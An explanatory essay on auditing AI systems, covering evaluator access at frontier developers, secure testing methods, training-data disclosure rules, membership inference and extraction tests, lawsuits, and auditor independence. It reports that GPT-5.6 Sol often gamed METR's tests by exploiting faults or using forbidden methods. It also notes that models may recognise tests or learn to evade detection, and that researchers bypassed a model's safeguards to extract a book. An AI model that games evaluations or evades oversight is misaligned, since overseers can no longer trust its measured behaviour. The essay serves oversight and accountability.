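Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on what the failure is. An employer might accept a model that misreads one date in a thousand, but nobody would accept one that gave one person in a thousand usable help with a biological weapon.

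The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. An auditor who puts 30 different names on each of 100 résumés has 3,000 tests, but if the model misreads one version of a résumé, it will probably misread the other 29. In the worst case, the auditor has only 100 independent results, and the upper limit is about 3%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real applicants send their résumés in a two-column layout that the software scrambles, and the auditor's test résumés all have one column. The model could pass every test and still fail 10 million times in a billion uses. The inputs of someone trying to misuse a model are even less like a random sample, since that person will keep trying until something works. This is why Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. An auditor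 with access to the developer's bug reports might learn about the two-column résumés quickly.

Recent models also show more signs of recognising tests, which weakens any evidence that depends on how they behave in one.

Even a representative test applies only to the version the auditor tested, which may be earlier than the one the developer releases. Later changes can also make a finding misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring between full audits. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how leading developers approach outside testing, explains that repeating a company's test may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact original prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. Frontier models can also give different answers to the same question, so two careful testers may get different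 results.

### What evaluators of frontier models get in 2026

Access varies widely, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get black-box access, limited information that they may be unable to verify, and days instead of weeks. The testing organisation Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with help from an AI model, miclchen cautions that testing may last less than seven days even when access begins seven days before launch.

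The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not explain what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- Black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates or models that pose little risk.
- Grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.
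- White-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest advances or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

They believe the lowest level of access meets the part of the code that accepts current "best practice". If they are right, a developer could comply while giving evaluators very little access.

OpenAI gave METR considerably more than that in June 2026. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's earlier replies to an "assurance checklist" had made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

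The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were still hard to interpret. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

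METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported misbehaviour by the model. But it said a cleaner record in future could be worrying, because a model might have learned to evade detection instead of improving its behaviour. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot show which has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

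OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### What six evaluators learned inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories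 and decides what falls into those categories.

Two of METR's reviews from that autumn show how much arrangements can differ within one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms. They read only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing. METR saw much more when it reviewed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its list, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included data on training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

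The extra access changed what METR could conclude. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

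METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Testing the public models would not have revealed what the private report said. Mowshowitz similarly argues that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace of progress has barely changed apart from one jump, but that unreleased models' scores make this hard to believe.

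METR's most useful evidence in this case seems to have come from records, unreleased models and interviews rather than from studying the weights. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access more than their argument for white-box access. But METR was asking about the pace of research, and an auditor checking whether a model had hidden abilities might need the weights more than the interviews.

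The auditor's greater access did not let the public see as much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress, which has the power to compel answers, to demand the full report.

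The arrangement is also voluntary and very new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warned that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

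### Giving access without giving away secrets

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers could accidentally pass on what it has learned. Proposals for limiting these risks differ mainly in whom everyone still has to trust.

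With on-site review, auditors work in a secure room on the developer's computers, so the model never leaves the building. Casper and colleagues point out that nuclear inspection works in a similar way, with the International Atomic Energy Agency employing more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They add that auditors may be less likely than employees to pass secrets to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire a developer's researchers. METR's work at Anthropic is the fullest recent trial of on-site review. This approach takes up the developer's staff time and office space, and the auditors still have to trust that the developer has shown them everything relevant.

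Auditors can also work remotely by sending their test program to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. In one version, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model with invented data, which they can inspect freely, then submit the tests to run on the real one. But a clever series of requests might let someone reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers be able to object to particular requests, with a third party settling disputes.

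Secure hardware goes a step further by protecting both sides' secrets. It uses an enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. An audit would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted questions.
3. The chip runs the test inside the enclave.
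4. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, containing digital fingerprints of the program and model it used.
5. Both sides receive the result, but neither sees the other's secrets.

The auditor can then keep its questions for future tests, and the developer cannot secretly substitute a safer model after agreeing on the fingerprint. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that the method works on a small scale. Their prototype, Attestable Audits, ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an openly available model.

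But everyone has to trust the chip. In October 2025 another group of researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which makes this a serious weakness in an audit, because the developer may own the machine and have a reason to cheat. Auditors could reduce the risk by using a computer in a neutral building, but the developer would have to let its encrypted model leave its premises.

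A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the private numbers used in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. When the auditor sends a test résumé, the developer returns the score with a proof that the committed model produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

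The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. A 2024 system called zkLLM reportedly took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 tests in a row would take a month. Frontier models are much larger, and a language model needs a new run for each word or part of a word it writes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably have to become more efficient and easier to operate before auditors could rely on them at scale. At least one enclave system still required all parties to be online at the same time.

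An attestation or a proof can establish that a particular model gave a particular score, but not that the test was a good one. It also doesn't show that customers are using the same model, unless the developer attests to the live service too. Neither method can replace a conversation with an engineer about why the company abandoned a worrying experiment. For records too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise them for the auditors, who would then have to trust its output.

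### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Researchers who work without a developer's permission avoid most of these negotiations but take on legal risks. Buolamwini and Gebru could test software that anyone could buy, but testing a recruitment website for discrimination may require fictitious job seekers, which many sites' terms of service forbid. American researchers who planned such a study feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but a test for discrimination does not obviously qualify.

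A company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close their account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with the help of volunteers. Facebook said the researchers had collected data without authorisation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI developers to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research.

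Brundage and colleagues want both legislators and developers to create such "safe harbors", provided auditors follow established best practices. Some condition is necessary, because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been testing it, and an auditor who carelessly leaks applicants' personal information should still be liable. But the condition should not depend on professional accreditation, which could exclude people like Buolamwini, who was a graduate student when she began the work that became Gender Shades.

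## Whether statements about training data can be checked

An evaluator working inside an AI company can ask to see its training data. Novelists and forum users whose writing may be in the data don't have that access, so they have to start from what the developer publishes. The European Union has required a public summary of training data for each new general-purpose model since August 2025, and California has required a statement about training data for generative AI systems since January 2026.

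### What the EU requires

Developers fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its first part covers the provider, the model, the languages in the data, the latest collection date and the amount of each kind of data, which developers report as a very broad range. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so two developers could tick the same box even if one used ten thousand times as much text as the other.

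The second part covers sources, and the detail required depends on the kind of source.

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public knowledge, otherwise a general description |
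| Websites it crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the main domain names |
| Its own users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Text or images made by AI | Which models produced them |

In the third part, the developer explains how it respected objections to text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

The rule on domain names is the most specific. A developer must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small company must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that crawled two million sites would list 200,000, and the careers forum could easily rank below all of them. The rule also covers only sites that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl's archive of the web counts as a public dataset, so a developer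 that got the forum's posts from there only has to name Common Crawl.

Even if the forum appeared on the list, the woman would not learn whether the developer had used her post. The Commission decided that naming individual works would go beyond a "summary". It recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask whether material from an unlisted site was used, but this is voluntary.

The summary is due when a developer releases a model in the EU. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows them to leave gaps in the summaries for these older models if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether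 a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has said it will not check whether a developer used particular works.

### What California requires

California's AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, requires a developer to post documentation about its training data on its website before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantially modified version of one, available to Californians. Orr counts twelve categories of information, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law doesn't require a list of websites, and there is no standard form.

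Shen and colleagues trace some of this vagueness to the bargaining over the bill. Legislators first asked for "a description" of the datasets, but weakened this to "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility. They later accepted general ranges for the amount of data.

AB 2013 also does not say who enforces it. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. A novelist could sue under the same law only if she had lost money because the developer failed to disclose its data, not just because it trained on her book.

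### What developers have published

According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), many developers seem to have waited for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their Californian statements first. OpenAI's short *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the total in the trillions of tokens. Google's statement is also short and covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, so readers cannot tell which data went into which product. Google does acknowledge that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's statement the most detailed of the three, with some information on how the company acquired and processed its data. The novelist could not learn from any of these statements whether the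 companies had used her book.

Large developers were slower to comply with the European rule. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data of three recent models, and the longest passage is a single paragraph. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports an exhaustive search that had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The same researchers point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that small teams had managed to publish good summaries while OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

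The threat of fines seems to have helped. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after it released the model. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, now counts 80 summaries. The lab has used a checklist of 242 questions to give 64 of them two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and one for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

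| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for. It found no summaries from IBM, ServiceNow, Writer or Almawave. Other companies have published summaries for only some of their models. OpenAI, for example, has one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may not need their own summary, because developers can use one document for several models trained on the same data.

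In August 2026 no developer had named the websites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, although Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots that a site's owner could search. Developers also used phrases such as "may use" to describe how they filtered illegal content, so it is unclear whether they filtered the data for a particular model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but it is dated 2 September and cannot describe data added later unless the company updates it.

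The lab's grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not whether the answers are true, so a developer could leave out a pirated dataset and still get an A+. This is less of a worry with the Swiss AI Initiative, which has published its data or the means to rebuild it, so outsiders can check its answers.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published a summary. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined.

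The office can also demand access to a model, and it has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers. The channel may be the better way to discover a missing dataset, because an employee who helped download the data would know about it, whereas the model provides only indirect evidence.

### Testing for a single document

Membership inference is the usual way to test whether a model was trained on a particular document. Training adjusts a model to predict the text in its training data, so it tends to give that text a higher probability than it otherwise would. A tester runs the document through the model, averages the probabilities of its words and flags the document if the result is unusually high.

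However, a model can easily predict some text it has never trained on, such as a standard privacy notice. Better tests allow for this by comparing the model with others trained without the document. These tests still make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters a great deal when most documents were not used in training.

Suppose a publisher has 10,000 documents, and a developer trained on 500 of them. A test correctly flags 5% of the documents that the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 25 true flags (5% of 500) and 95 false ones (1% of 9,500). Of the 120 flagged documents, 25, or 21%, were in the training data, and the test missed the other 475 training documents. The table shows the results for lower false-flag rates.

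| Unused documents wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 25 | About 10 | 72% |
| 0.01% | 25 | About 1 | 96% |

A test with a very low false-flag rate would be useful to the publisher even if it missed most of the documents. Researchers have had trouble building one for large language models. Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference in 2017 and had considerable success with small classifiers. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that existing methods barely beat guessing in most settings. A single document has little effect on a language model because the training set is so large and training often uses each document only once or a few times.

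Some earlier successes at detecting whether a document was in a model's training data turned out to be illusory. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr found that, in the collections researchers used to test detection methods, the documents from the training data were often older than the others. They got better results than the published methods by using clues such as dates in the text, without consulting the model.

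The strongest evidence so far is in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models, with up to a billion parameters, so that they knew exactly which documents each was trained on. Their tests for whether a document was in the training data worked better than chance, but given one document from the training data and one from outside it, they would identify the training document less than 70% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 50% by chance. An outsider testing a frontier model would also lack comparison models of the same size, which are far too expensive to train.

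Zhang, Das and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2025). To use a flag as proof, the novelist would need to know how often the test flags books like hers by mistake. The only sure way to find out is to retrain the model without her book, which only the developer can do. If she tests other books instead, they may differ from hers in style, date or popularity, which could affect the result.

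### Testing a whole dataset

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals. Suppose that training on an article raises its score by 0.1 standard deviations, which is far too little to detect for a single article. If the publisher compares 1,000 articles that the developer may have used with 1,000 similar ones that it cannot have used, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/1,000), or about 0.045. The expected difference is 2.2 times as large, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about once in 80 tries. With 5,000 articles in each group, the expected difference would be five times the standard error, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

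In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini and colleagues used this approach on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They correctly distinguished parts of the data the models had trained on from parts held back, with no false positives. However, they used a fairly loose threshold for significance, a one-in-ten chance of error.

The publisher's main problem is finding articles that resemble the published ones but that the developer cannot have trained on. Unpublished drafts might work if they are as polished as the finished articles, but newer articles would not, since they discuss different events. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, trained a model to write the comparison texts and corrected for differences between its writing and the originals. They detected training data with few false positives, but a court would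 have to accept that the correction was good enough.

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, allows a cleaner comparison. A model that has never seen the questions should not assign a higher probability to their published order than to a random one. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), Oren and colleagues shuffled the questions many times and checked whether a model assigned the published order an unusually high probability. The method does not help the novelist, because her chapters have a natural order to which any good model would assign a higher probability.

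### Planting a marker

Website owners can avoid the comparison problem by preparing before a model is trained. The careers forum could generate 1,000 random strings of characters, pick one at random, hide it in its pages and keep the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, the forum measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the forum's pages, the published string is no different from the rest, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable.

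This is much stronger evidence than ordinary membership inference because the forum created the comparison itself and knows the exact odds of a chance result. It should deposit all the strings with a third party beforehand, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing its marker after seeing the results. One result would still not be conclusive if many people ran the same test. If 1,000 websites each tested a model that had used none of them, on average one marker would rank first by chance. If a forum planted two independent markers, the odds of both ranking first by chance would be one in a million.

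Early markers had to be repeated many times to be detected. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) found that random-looking strings could be reliably detected in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, only if they appeared at least 90 times. Such markers may be removed before training, because developers routinely remove repeated text and could program a crawler to delete meaningless strings.

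*STAMP Your Content* (2025), by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, describes a less conspicuous method. The owner of a set of documents has an AI model rephrase each one several times, publishes one version and keeps the others private. If the model being tested consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones, it was probably trained on them. Using training data they had assembled themselves, the researchers detected four benchmarks that each appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide for their best models.

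A marker shows that the forum's text reached the model, but not how. The developer may have got it from Common Crawl or bought it from a data vendor. Markers are also no use for text that was online before anyone thought of planting them, including most of the books and articles in current lawsuits.

Proof of copying does not guarantee success in court. The lyrics website Genius hid the words "red handed" in its lyrics, spelled in Morse code with straight and curly apostrophes, and found the same pattern in Google's search results. Genius sued in 2019 and lost. It did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the courts held that copyright law overrode its claim that Google had broken the site's terms of service.

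### Getting a model to reproduce its training text

The most persuasive evidence of what a model was trained on is often training text that the model reproduces. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data, partly by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

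Researchers have since recovered almost entire books. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% without a bypass. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

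A model might piece together a short passage from fragments, but not most of a novel. A Munich court reasoned similarly in November 2025 in a case the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

Extraction works best for famous books, which appear on the web in many copies and quotations. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, meaning that it would reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13%. Someone relying on extraction alone might have concluded that Meta had not trained on Kadrey's books, but evidence in a lawsuit against Meta, in which he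 was the lead plaintiff, established that it had.

Extracting a book from a model is good proof that the developer trained on it, but failing to extract it proves very little. Testers can't compile a complete list of a model's training data this way, because most of the data can't be recovered. Extraction also doesn't show whether the developer bought the book, found it on a website or downloaded it from a pirate library.

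### Proving which data a model was trained on

A developer that wants people to believe its statement could prove that it trained the model on the data it declared. The simplest kind of proof relies on repeating parts of the training:

1. Before training, the developer publishes digital fingerprints of its data, which fix the contents without revealing them.
2. It also fixes the model's random starting point and the order in which it will use the data.
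3. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the model.
4. An auditor chooses some of the intervals between saved copies at random and repeats the training for them with the declared data.
5. If the results match the developer's copies, the auditor accepts those intervals.

Suppose the developer saves 10,000 copies of the model during training and uses undeclared data in 1% of the intervals between copies. An auditor who repeats the training for 300 randomly chosen intervals has a 95% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>), using about 3% of the original computation. If the developer used undeclared data in only one interval, the chance falls to 3%.

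The match is also never exact, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. An auditor has to tolerate small differences, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Jia and colleagues proposed such a system in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and several of them later published attacks on such systems in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023).

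With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor would not have to repeat the training or see the data. But in a 2024 prototype by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proving one training step of an image model with only 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

Showing that a book was in the declared data is fairly easy, because the developer only has to produce the book and its fingerprint. Showing that nothing else influenced the model is much harder, even with a perfect proof of every training step. The developer might have started from a model already trained on pirated books, so the proof has to begin from random starting weights. The developer might also have had another model summarise those books and then declared only the summaries. The list of declared data would be complete,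 but the new model would still have been trained on plots and characters from books that aren't on it.

Fingerprints also match only exact copies. As Shen and colleagues explain, even a small change to a text produces a different fingerprint, so an author searching for her edition would miss a copy with different page headings. A useful search would have to look for similar passages, paraphrases and translations, and somebody would have to decide how similar a text must be to count as hers.

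### What lawsuits have uncovered

Courts can order a developer to hand over its records. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery has revealed more about developers' use of pirated books than any test of a model has.

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Their complaint focused on the Pile, an open collection of text that included the pirated books in Books3. Discovery then revealed much larger sources. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror, in 2022. It later bought millions of printed books and scanned them.

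No test of Anthropic's models could have shown whether they were trained on bought or pirated books, since a model learns the same words from either. Anthropic had also kept pirated copies that it decided not to use for training, which mattered because Judge Alsup's finding of fair use covered training but not the pirated copies.

He then allowed the authors to represent everyone whose books were in the two pirate collections and met certain conditions, such as timely copyright registration. Damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 per work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The final list had about 482,000 works, so the payment was roughly $3,000 per work before legal fees. The lawyers could compile the list because Anthropic still had catalogues of the files it had downloaded. The settlement ended the case before a trial,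 and the public never got a complete account of what Anthropic's models were trained on.

Discovery in other cases has gone less smoothly. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors' representatives could inspect OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. They could not bring recording devices and could take only limited notes. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches only for exact phrases may miss paraphrased or translated copies.

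The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines that the company had set up. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of searching, their lawyers reported that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, which the lawyers needed to trace where the newspapers' articles had been used. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had requested.

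A court also cannot inspect data that no longer exists. In 2022, before any of these authors sued, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books from Library Genesis. In November 2025, a judge ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion. The messages may show why OpenAI deleted the datasets, but they cannot fully replace them.

Discovery is slow and expensive, and it helps only people who have enough evidence to start a lawsuit. Much of what it uncovers stays confidential. European courts usually give claimants far less access to an opponent's files. In a recent case, a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training on press articles infringes copyright. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised that the questions on training were hypothetical, because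 nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. His opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges agree, a publisher may need evidence about a developer's data before it can get an answer on the law.

### The TRAIN Act

The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act would let copyright owners question developers without suing them first. The bill was introduced in the US Congress in January 2026 and is in committee, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could obtain a subpoena requiring the developer to confirm or deny it. If the developer ignored the subpoena, courts would presume in any later lawsuit that it had copied the work, unless it could show otherwise.

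This is close to the yes-or-no access that Shen and colleagues think authors need. Developers have resisted the idea. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative urged Californian legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. The representative said AI companies were working more closely with copyright holders and legislators should focus on specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes.

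Arnall Golden Gregory, a law firm, doubts that the bill would achieve much, because a developer that ignored a subpoena would lose only an argument about copying and could still claim fair use. The criticism is reasonable, but *Bartz* suggests that confirming a copy can help an author more than the firm thinks. An author who knows that a developer has her book can ask where it came from, and in *Bartz* the source of the books cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

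The more serious weakness is that a subpoena produces another statement by the developer. A developer that kept poor records might search for a title, find nothing and honestly but wrongly answer "no", while a dishonest one might lie and hope not to be caught. But lying to 10,000 authors individually would be riskier than publishing one vague summary, because the developer could not know which authors had planted a marker in their text, which books a researcher might later extract from the model, or which author would sue and obtain its files.

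## Who should choose, pay and supervise auditors

An auditor with access to a developer's files could catch a false answer about training data that an author without that access would have to accept. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the audit covers, so an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient.

Some invented figures show how strong that reason can be. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $20,000 a year from checking a hiring model and hopes to keep the client for five years, for a total of $100,000. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $50,000 on average. If an inspector re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false report, the penalty must exceed $250,000 to outweigh that loss. If the client could not replace the auditor, an honest report would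 cost the auditor nothing, and a small penalty would be enough to deter a false one.

Few auditors make this calculation consciously. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A client can also use the brief to limit what an honest auditor examines, as the HireVue audit showed.

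### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company loses control of its auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to have a yearly audit. A private firm visited each factory three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution board.

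As safeguards, the system required auditors to renew their state certification every two years, allowed it to be revoked for false reports, and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

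In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
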